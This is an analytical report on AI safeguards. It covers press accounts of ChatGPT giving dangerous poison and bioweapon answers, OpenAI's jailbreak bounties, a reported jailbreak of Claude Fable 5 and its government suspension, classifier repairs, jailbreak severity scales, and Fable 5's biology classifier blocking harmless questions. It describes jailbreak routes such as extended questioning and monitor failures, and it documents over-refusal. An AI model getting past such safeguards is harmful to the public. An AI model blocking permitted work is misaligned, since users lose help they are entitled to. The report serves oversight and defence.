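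The AI Security Institute did better, again with inside knowledge of the monitors. One of its jailbreaks got past every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card. The company argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account. That may be true of someone who develops a jailbreak by trial and error, but someone who copies a finished one would make far fewer failed attempts for reviewers to notice.

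### What the Journal reported

On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into how people had used ChatGPT since the previous summer. Its sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies, as well as policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*).

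Hundreds of users around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests were about poisons. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* reports that other users asked how to spread pathogens or alter a virus so that an existing vaccine would not work against it. Pearl reads the Journal's report as strongly implying that these were real users and not hired testers, although it doesn't fully explain how anyone identified them. The Journal could not say whether the users wanted a weapon or were testing the chatbot's limits, according to *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* from the Romanian news outlet Realitatea.

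ChatGPT answered some of the requests. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed conversations and judged some answers "deadly accurate", in the words of the Journal's sources. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some users got step-by-step instructions that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. How often this happened is unknown. Business Today reports that OpenAI's safeguards blocked most of the requests but gives no number, and the other outlets don't repeat the claim.

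None of the outlets reports that anyone went on to make or use a weapon. Even with an accurate answer, a novice still has to get materials and carry out each step, and the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant improvement in what novices could do. Pearl thinks a reliable book is probably still more dangerous than a chatbot. The Decoder leaves open whether chatbots create new dangers or only make existing information easier to find. The Journal's findings show that the safeguards failed in particular conversations, but they don't measure uplift.

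OpenAI banned the users but did not report them to the authorities, and no American law required it to. That decision looks questionable in one case. According to Realitatea, a user who had received detailed instructions for making a toxin then reportedly referred to an intention to kill his parents. OpenAI told the Journal that it refers cases to the police when it considers the danger credible and real. A stated wish to kill particular people sounds close to the "extreme cases" in the company's launch documents, but the reviewers may have known something about the user that the press did not report.

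In its reply to the Journal, OpenAI also said that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release and can identify and disrupt attempts to get dangerous biological information. A spokesperson described the safeguards as "significantly stronger" than before. In these accounts of the reply, OpenAI does not dispute that some of the answers were accurate.

### The argument over refusing more

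By 2024, OpenAI's internal tests had reportedly shown that a user could get increasingly dangerous biological guidance from ChatGPT through extended questioning, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*. After GPT-5's release, employees kept finding problematic answers.

Executives resisted the obvious response, which was to make the model refuse more. They reportedly told staff that the models should not say "no" too often, because public-health workers and drug researchers depend on them. Refusals do hinder such work. The same article describes Claude's restrictions getting in the way of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Refusals also drive away customers, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each consideration influenced the executives.

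The executives' position seems to conflict with the launch documents, in which OpenAI said that its policy erred on the side of caution and that refusing harmless questions was the more likely mistake. But both could be true, because a model can refuse many students and still answer a persistent person with bad intentions if its refusals depend on how a question sounds rather than on what the answer would let someone do.

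The Decoder also writes, citing the Journal, that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn of 2025. This seems inconsistent with the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI amended in April 2026 and which still describes the launch as High. GPT-5.6, a later family of models, has the same rating. The Journal may have meant an internal assessment separate from the published rating, but The Decoder's account is too short to confirm this.

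### How the launch claims held up

OpenAI's published figures already implied some failures, so the investigation does not prove that the safeguards performed worse than advertised. Suppose that 300 users each asked GPT-5 ten dangerous questions. If the model gave safe answers 95.7% of the time, as it did on the prompts resembling real traffic, it would write about 129 unsafe answers. If the two monitors then caught 80% of those, about 26 would still reach users. This estimate is rough because the rates come from different test sets and the number of questions is invented. Still, based on the launch figures, we would expect roughly a few dozen unsafe answers to reach hundreds of determined users.

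The safeguards described at launch may not have been involved in every failure. Pearl dates the requests to the summer of 2025, The Decoder says they have continued since then, and Realitatea dates the conversations behind the findings to early 2026. OpenAI did not treat all its 2025 models as High; o4-mini, for example, was below the threshold. Without knowing which model gave which answer on which date, outsiders can't tell whether the monitors missed an answer, classified it as acceptable or were never applied to it.

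OpenAI made a stronger claim about enforcement. It said that if a dangerous answer reached a user, it would detect this and respond before the misuse led to severe harm. The bans are evidence that it does detect some of these users, and no severe harm has come to light. But the press reports don't include how long each user kept their account after the first dangerous answer, which is what Teran wanted to know, and they can't include the number of users OpenAI never noticed.

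The predominance of poisons exposes a weakness in the plan. OpenAI based its enforcement on a project to acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, which would give the company weeks or months to spot a pattern and close the account. Someone who wants to poison a relative may need only one good answer, and a ban the next day would come too late. Poisons also fall outside OpenAI's definition of high-risk dual-use biology because they don't reproduce, although the monitors could still classify help with making one as weaponization and block it. A single poisoning could easily be the more likely crime, though it would not be the kind of mass harm the High threshold addresses.

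### A bounty with private results

The bug bounty is OpenAI's main way of finding failures before a malicious user does. The company opened one when it launched ChatGPT agent, and has since changed the terms as it released new models. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set ten questions on biology and chemistry, while *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set five on biology. Applications for the 2026 program opened on 23 April, and testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

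On 9 July, before that round had finished, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was turning the bounty into a standing private programme and doubling the top reward.

| Programme | Model in scope | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in Codex Desktop only | 5 | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July |
| Standing, from July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Not stated | $50,000 |

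To win the main prize in the GPT-5.5 round, a participant had to find one prompt that got answers to all five questions, starting from a fresh conversation and without triggering moderation.

Cutting the test from ten questions to five made it easier to pass. If a jailbreak had an 80% chance of working on each question independently, it would work on all five about 33% of the time and on all ten about 11% of the time. In practice, some questions are harder than others, so the difference depends on which five OpenAI kept or wrote. A success in the later round would therefore not show that GPT-5.5's safeguards were weaker than GPT-5's.

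The rule also excludes many important failures. A prompt that works on four of the five questions doesn't qualify, and neither does a separate prompt for each question. The GPT-5 round offered $10,000 to the first team that answered every question using several prompts, but the later programmes let OpenAI decide whether to pay for partial success. Extended questioning, the weakness that OpenAI's staff had reportedly found by 2024, doesn't fit the single-prompt test well, so someone could get a dangerous answer that way without winning the bounty. Researchers at Cisco reportedly needed up to five turns of conversation to get past the safeguards of ChatGPT and two rival chatbots.

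The restriction to Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application, further limits what the result can show. Most of the public uses ChatGPT, where the model's instructions, tools and monitoring may all differ. A jailbreak found in Codex would be a good reason to check ChatGPT for the same fault, but finding none in Codex for three months would be weak evidence that ChatGPT was secure.

A bounty without a winner is much weaker evidence about the safeguards than a confirmed universal jailbreak, which proves that they can fail completely. As with Anthropic's trials, the strength of that evidence depends on how many hours participants spent testing. OpenAI's July announcement doesn't say how many people took part in the GPT-5.5 round, how many hours they spent, or whether anyone had won.

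Participants are unlikely to disclose their results either, because their nondisclosure agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Even someone who failed after a month of trying can't describe the attempt. Someone who succeeded can't warn another developer whose model may have the same weakness, or tell the public if OpenAI is slow to fix it.

OpenAI also chooses the testers from people it already trusts and applicants with relevant experience. This keeps dangerous material away from strangers and probably improves the quality of the reports. But the testers may think alike, and they have more to lose than an anonymous attacker. The larger reward may attract more skilled applicants or persuade them to spend longer on the problem. OpenAI may be offering more because jailbreaks have become harder to find, or only because it wants more people to look for them.

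Some secrecy is necessary because a published jailbreak would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. But a developer can report the number of attempts, the hours spent, how severe each success was and how long it took to fix, without revealing how any attack worked. Anthropic published the number of attempts and high-risk successes for four versions of its classifiers, and OpenAI gave similar counts for Gray Swan's tests of GPT-5. If OpenAI published the same figures for its bounties, outsiders could calculate how much evidence a round without a winner provides that the safeguards work.

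## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: a reported jailbreak, a suspension and a new classifier

Developers keep most jailbreak reports private, as the terms of the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties require. In June 2026 one report became public because it led the US government to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic then published an account of what had failed, how it had retested the failure and what it had changed. The report concerned cybersecurity, but Anthropic also uses classifiers for biology, including a separate one on Fable 5. It would face many of the same problems in judging and fixing a biological jailbreak.

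### Three days of public access

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted organisations, for defensive work under Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was open to the public, so only its safeguards kept ordinary users from the abilities of Mythos 5.

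In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours red-teaming them. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic concluded that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model.

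The statement doesn't give an exact number of hours. As with Anthropic's first classifier trial, a few thousand hours without a success would not show that universal jailbreaks are very rare. The result is also weak evidence about narrower jailbreaks, which Anthropic expected people to find. The company planned to catch successful attacks through monitoring, and required customer data to be kept for 30 days partly for that purpose.

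In July, Anthropic described the four categories that the classifiers sort requests into. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability), is work that security professionals do every day but that closely resembles an attack. Low-risk dual use tends to be defensive and includes finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Benign use includes debugging and fixing known flaws.

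Anthropic wants the classifiers to block prohibited and high-risk requests and let benign ones through. The classifiers also block a large share of low-risk requests as a safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets answers to requests within this margin, because those answers aren't dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour.

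Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Shortly afterwards Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was in contact with White House officials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

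At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that a source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to do so.

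On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access on 1 July. Fable 5 had been public for three days before the suspension, which kept it from the public for more than two weeks.

### The retest on weaker models

Anthropic's main argument was that the Amazon researchers had got nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't have got elsewhere. When it tested weaker models, several of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tried eight models on the exploit, and all of them wrote the same demonstration. These were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and five weaker Claude models, down to Haiku 4.5.

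The harm a jailbreak can do depends on uplift, meaning how much it helps an attacker beyond what they could already do. Kimi K2.7 is open source, so an attacker can run it without any developer watching. If it finds the same flaws as a stronger model, the attacker gains nothing by jailbreaking the stronger model to find them.

A retest of this kind is easier in cybersecurity than in biology. A tester can run exploit code on an isolated machine to see whether it works. Nobody can safely try out two models' answers about a pathogen, so a developer needs specialists to compare them by reading them.

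In its published retest, Anthropic reports that the weaker models "could" produce the results, but not how many attempts they needed or how much help they had. If Fable 5 found a flaw on its first attempt and Haiku 4.5 needed fifty, Fable 5 would still save an attacker time.

A more serious limitation is that the retest covers only the results in Amazon's report. The researchers may have tried their technique on code with simple flaws, and it might also work on code with flaws that only Fable 5 can find. The weaker models would then match the examples in the report but not what an attacker could do with the technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but neither of its posts describes trying it on harder code, which would be the most direct test.

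Anthropic's description of the exploit code is also hard to reconcile with its own categories. It called the whole incident a borderline case within the safety margin that "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work". Yet in its July list, Anthropic puts exploit development under high-risk dual use and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The list makes an exception for vulnerabilities that other models can find, but no such exception for exploits. By the company's own definitions, at least one answer in the report seems to have fallen outside the safety margin, even if it was harmless in practice.

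### The government's reasons and its critics

Anthropic said the directive gave no specific details of the national security concern. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The analysis adds that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak, and said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

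Officials had a reasonable case for caution. They knew that only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, and they had reason to fear Mythos. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* cites a report that the National Security Agency had Mythos breaking into classified systems within hours. When outsiders got past the safeguards in the first few days, officials couldn't be sure how much more the same technique could bypass. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with them that the bypass was narrow, but he had an obvious interest in keeping the model available. The fuller review with the government and Amazon took another two weeks.

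But the government chose a blunt measure. CNAS describes it as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it an escalation that would require companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. A foreign national is no more likely than an American to have the technique, so the directive only makes sense as a way to reduce the number of people who could try it, or to force Anthropic to act.

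Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall a model because of one narrow jailbreak, new releases across the industry would essentially stop. No developer can currently rule out such jailbreaks. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and said she was not being paid. In comments that Willison reproduced on 16 June, she said Fable 5 had done ordinary defensive work by finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix. She thought Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Willison added that non-technical decision-makers had heard for months that models able to "craft cyber attacks" were uniquely dangerous, and now looked ready to ban any model that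 could help secure code.

Techzine considered the bypass minor at most and the American response out of proportion, though it admitted that it knew little about the specifics. It also accused Anthropic of trying to write a rulebook for the whole industry.

The evidence now public supports the critics' view of how serious the reported results were. But most of it comes from Anthropic, and Moussouris saw the report because Anthropic chose to show it to her. Officials may also have known of other findings, since CNAS mentions several companies and Anthropic's account covers only Amazon's findings.

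### The new classifier and its cost

Although Anthropic considered the bypass minor, it worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker.

When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. This is an odd remedy for the tasks that Amazon reported, because Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit in Anthropic's own retest. For those tasks, the fallback may well give the user what the classifier just blocked. The classifier makes a real difference only when somebody uses the technique on a task that Opus 4.8 can't do. Guarding against that is sensible, but Anthropic's retest did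 not settle whether it can happen.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's post doesn't say how much more often, although the company published a figure for a similar repair to its biology classifiers in 2025. An equivalent figure would have let programmers judge how much the change would disrupt their work. Even a small increase affects many people because coding is a common use of these models.

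Moussouris predicted roughly this drawback. Anthropic puts debugging in its benign category, which the classifiers are not supposed to block. But a request to check code looks much the same whether the code contains a trivial flaw or one that only Fable 5 could find, and the person asking often doesn't know which it contains.

Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards in place before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", and The Record also describes an endorsement. Anthropic's post includes no figures from these tests, such as hours spent or number of jailbreaks found, so the verdict is hard to compare with other red-teaming.

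CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the directive. If Anthropic has described CAISI's view accurately, the department's testers thought highly of the original safeguards, which makes the suspension harder to justify. The endorsement came at the end of a negotiation that both sides presumably wanted to finish. In the settlement, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

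### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had argued about how serious the bypass was without any agreed way to measure it. In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It combines scores for four properties of a jailbreak:

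- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique in the first place.

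If the capability gain is zero, assessors stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise they add the four scores to get a minimum level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow technique revealed one critical unknown flaw in widely used software, if nobody could fix the weakness soon, or if the jailbreak became more dangerous when combined with another.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a harmless example of a common database attack, taken from widely available tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

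In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a founding member, published version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, calls the two documents "strikingly similar" but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the Forum's version. The Forum's version scores each property from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope together measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Kumari's *Explained* reports that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on the ratings before then.

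Two invented reports show how the Forum's scoring works. In the first, someone publicly posts a prompt that anyone can copy. The prompt gets a model to automatically check an old web program for one well-known flaw, which free scanners also find. In the second, a professional team spends months and a large computing budget on a technique that gives it the full abilities of the unguarded model. The technique works for both finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing malware, but an expert has to steer the model throughout.

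| Property | Public prompt | Professional technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: free scanners do the same | 3: matches the unguarded model |
| Capability scope | 0: works for one flaw only | 3: works for two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | 3: a novice can run it | 0: needs constant expert steering |
| Ease of discovery | 3: anyone can look it up | 0: took months and a large budget |
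| Sum | 6 | 6 |

The two totals are the same, although the professional technique is more worrying. The rule on capability gain separates them. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum's framework uses the capability gain score as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so the public prompt stays at the bottom however easy it is to use. If someone later turned the professional technique into a simple program and posted it online, its last two scores would rise to 3 and its total to 12, even though the model had not changed.

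If Anthropic's retest is right, the technique Amazon found provided no capability gain and would score CJS-0 on Anthropic's draft scale. The technique may have been very easy to use, but ease of use doesn't affect the score when there is no capability gain. An official who suspected that the technique would also work on harder targets would score capability gain higher and reach a very different result. The two sides could use the scale to describe their disagreement, but they would still need to test the technique on harder code to settle it.

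The baseline for capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been severe, because the company assumes that no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain, since every scanner detects the flaw.

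This is a sensible way to measure what one more jailbreak adds. But the baseline includes other companies' models, some of which have weaker safeguards. If another developer releases a powerful model that anyone can misuse, jailbreaks of a well-guarded model with similar abilities will get lower scores, even though attackers have become more capable. The ratings are therefore useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but they can't show whether overall risk is falling.

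### From one known technique to unknown ones

The 99% block rate shows that the repair works on the technique it was built for, but repeated attempts could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 69 attempts would give a 50% chance of at least one success. Anthropic's monitoring might catch someone who made that many attempts, and the company expects the answers that get through to be of little use.

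The figure is much weaker evidence about unknown techniques. A classifier that has learned to recognise dangerous requests in general and one that has learned only the features of this particular technique could both block 99% of attacks, but only the first would be likely to stop a new kind of attack. In 2025, Anthropic's biology classifiers similarly did much better against automated test prompts than against human testers.

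A developer can learn more by withholding some techniques from training and testing the classifier on them. Anthropic did something similar with its biology classifiers, training them on older attacks and testing them on later ones. An equivalent test for Fable 5 would use techniques quite different from Amazon's. The redeployment post gives only the result for the reported technique.

Outside testing provides some evidence about other known methods. In July, after Fable 5 had returned, FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks. Experts guided 500 of these, and a program assembled the rest at random. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), none was a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in any of the risk areas tested, which included biology and cybersecurity. If we treat the 1,500 attacks as a random sample,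 the 95% upper bound on the share of similar attacks that would succeed is 3/1,500, or 0.2%. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000.

That is encouraging, but it applies only to attacks built from public techniques. FAR.AI's test also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that one has elicited help with cyberattacks from that model too. FAR.AI also counted an attack only if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area, so a technique as narrow as Anthropic says the one in Amazon's report was would probably not have counted.

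To find narrow failures as well, Anthropic opened a reporting programme on HackerOne at the end of June for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The Record describes it as a bug bounty, although Anthropic's announcement mentions no payment. The programme invites reports of any potential cyber jailbreak, whereas Anthropic's biology bounty pays for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it has set no public deadline for less severe ones.

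## Fable 5's biology classifier: measuring and reducing wrongful blocks

Users complained that Fable 5's biology safeguards blocked too many requests, while Anthropic and the US government were arguing over what its cyber safeguards had let through. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model in June with a classifier that blocked almost all biology requests. Blocked requests went to a less capable Claude model (Claude Opus 5 by August). On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower classifier and reported that it had cut these fallbacks by about 85%.

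### Why Anthropic blocked almost everything

Anthropic's assessments indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The model outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give practical help with others.

Dangerous biology requests are also hard to tell from useful ones. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started with components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning a weapon can describe the work as this kind of research, and Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to do so. It cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, in which they judged that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

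A classifier that can separate such cases takes time to build and test. Anthropic says waiting for one would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including programmers who never ask about biology, so it released the model with a crude classifier and planned to refine it. At the launch, Anthropic warned that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes block harmless requests.

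### What users met

The warning may have understated the problem. Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* describes a screenshot of Fable 5 declining the request "Tell me about mitochondria." Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, said that the model refused everything he typed, including "hello". He suspected that the biological topics in his chat history were responsible. If he was right, a biologist's chat history could prevent them from using the model even for unrelated tasks, such as help with a spreadsheet.

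The complaints resumed when Fable 5 came back on 1 July after its suspension by the government. Users posted screenshots of blocked questions about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly and what the main unsolved problems in cancer research are, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). The notice shown with the blocks described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now".

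Screenshots can't show how often this happened, because people rarely post questions that weren't blocked. But they are consistent with Anthropic's statement, quoted in Mint, that it had been necessary to "block most queries tied to biology work".

Many users called these blocks refusals, though a fallback should still produce an answer. In one of the July cases, the user got a basic explanation of mitochondria along with the notice. Any recent Claude model can explain mitochondria, so that user lost very little. A fallback hurts users more when the question is hard enough that the stronger model would answer it better, so the most ridiculed blocks were probably among the least harmful.

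Public-health researchers reported more serious trouble, but it may not have involved Fable 5. Digital Trends reported that Claude hindered staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, but didn't name the model. By 10 May, a month before Fable 5's release, a forum user called pell had posted a notice from Claude Opus 4.7 in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*. The notice said that the model's additional safety measures occasionally paused "normal, safe chats", and it offered the option of continuing with the older Sonnet 4. Wrongful blocks of this kind therefore predate Fable 5, and repairing its classifier wouldn't necessarily fix them in other models.

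### The August revision

Anthropic first rewrote the classifier's constitution, the list of rules about what to allow and block, describing the harmless uses of biology in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then made new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked the result.

For example, if the new rules explicitly allow help with test results, the classifier can learn that a patient's question about a positive hepatitis test is harmless even though it mentions a virus.

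Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks for users asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork, and more help for health professionals with clinical tasks. The new classifier still blocks dual-use requests, including in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 therefore wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic also kept a safety margin, so some very low-risk questions still trigger a fallback.

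### What an 85% fall can show

The 85% figure comes from Anthropic's testing across its products, and it measures how much blocking fell, not the share of requests still blocked. If the old classifier blocked 95 of every 100 biology requests, a fall of 85% would leave about 14 blocked. The figure is also an average, and the change varies widely between users. Most of a student's questions might now get through, while a virologist might notice hardly any improvement, because Anthropic still intends to block much of what virologists ask.

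Anthropic presented the revision as a reduction in false positives, but the figure counts all biology fallbacks, including correct ones. The two are easy to confuse because whether a block is correct depends on Anthropic's rules. If a scientist designing a vaccine asks a detailed virology question, the classifier is correct to block it because the request is on the blocked list, even though the scientist is harmless. If Anthropic changed the rules to allow such requests, the same block would be a false positive.

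A developer can reduce blocks by moving the classifier's boundary, which usually increases false negatives, or by making the classifier better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, which can reduce both kinds of error. Anthropic says it moved the boundary and that the classifier also became better at recognising subtle differences. To see how much each change contributed, an outsider would need the false negative rates before and after the revision, which the announcement doesn't give. Anthropic says only that it verified the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

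An invented example shows why the count of fallbacks can't fill this gap. Suppose a model has 10 million conversations a day, 10 of them dangerous. The classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The developer then revises it and cuts the false flags by 85%. The revised classifier could catch as many dangerous conversations as before, or its catch rate could drop to 90%.

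| Per day | Before revision | After, still catching 95% | After, catching 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations caught | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Dangerous conversations missed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| All flags | 10,009.5 | 1,509.5 | 1,509 |
| Fall in all flags | | 84.9% | 84.9% |

In the last column, missed conversations double from one every two days to one a day, which adds about 180 a year, but the fall in flags is the same to the first decimal place. Dangerous conversations are so rare that even a classifier that missed all ten would reduce flags by nearly the same percentage, about 85.0%.

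Complaints from users wouldn't reveal the change either, because a person who gets a dangerous answer has no reason to report it. The 8,500 people whom the classifier no longer blocks each day will notice, and some will say they are pleased.

The developer can measure the change by running both classifiers on the same dangerous requests, if there are enough of them. With 100 requests, a classifier that catches 95% would miss about five and one that catches 90% would miss about ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 requests, they would miss about 50 and 100, a difference that is hard to explain by chance. Anthropic presumably did something like this when it verified the new classifier. It has published such figures before, including the attack success rate and false positive rate after an experimental repair to its 2025 classifiers. Publishing only a percentage would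 do little to help an attacker.

Even that test would have a weakness, because the revised rules create new exceptions. Someone who knows the classifier now allows clinical questions has a reason to disguise a dangerous request as a clinical one. Test requests written before the revision would include few such attempts, so testers would need to write new ones. Anthropic says it requires its classifiers to be robust to jailbreaks, but it reports no red-teaming results for the August version.

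None of this suggests that the revision made Fable 5 less safe. The original classifier blocked questions about caterpillars, and a developer can allow those without allowing questions about weapons. Because the classifier started out so crude, the first large cut in false positives was probably the easiest to make safely. Further cuts will be harder, because the harmless requests that are still blocked look more like dangerous ones.

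If the catch rate did fall as in the last column, the developer would have avoided 17,000 wrongful blocks for each additional dangerous conversation it missed. A block that sends a student to a slightly weaker model does almost no harm. Most misses probably do no harm either, since a dangerous answer is only one step toward a weapon, but a developer who thinks that one miss in a million could contribute to a pandemic might still reject that tradeoff.

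### Trusted access

A classifier has to judge a request mainly from its text, and a vaccine researcher and a weapons developer may send the same text. Trusted access reduces this problem by adding information about who is asking. Trusted access is the only remedy Anthropic offers professional biologists, because the company doesn't intend to open dual-use biology to all of Fable's users.

In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced a team plan for verified heads of academic and non-profit laboratories, and invited researchers to apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. Researchers in biology and chemistry would still run into Fable's blocks for the time being.

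Anthropic has since opened the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. The Mythos models matter most because they let verified scientists use abilities that Fable's classifier keeps from the public. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the same arrangement for the 5.1 models. By November 2026, vetted life scientists could apply to use the newest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

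Anthropic still monitors these users, and by default it keeps their conversations with Mythos models for 30 days to check them for misuse. That may deter a drug company that doesn't want its unpublished molecules on somebody else's servers. Anthropic is therefore developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would make monitoring compatible with zero data retention by running automated checks on prompts and answers stored in the customer's own systems. Until it is ready, Anthropic lets some verified cybersecurity customers keep their existing zero-retention arrangements with Mythos 5.2, but this exception doesn't cover the life-sciences programme.

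OpenAI runs two programmes of its own. One loosens the safeguards on its general models. The other gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a specialist model that can help plan experiments and troubleshoot laboratory work in the kind of detail OpenAI trains its public models to leave out. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a help page for an earlier version of the scheme, acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

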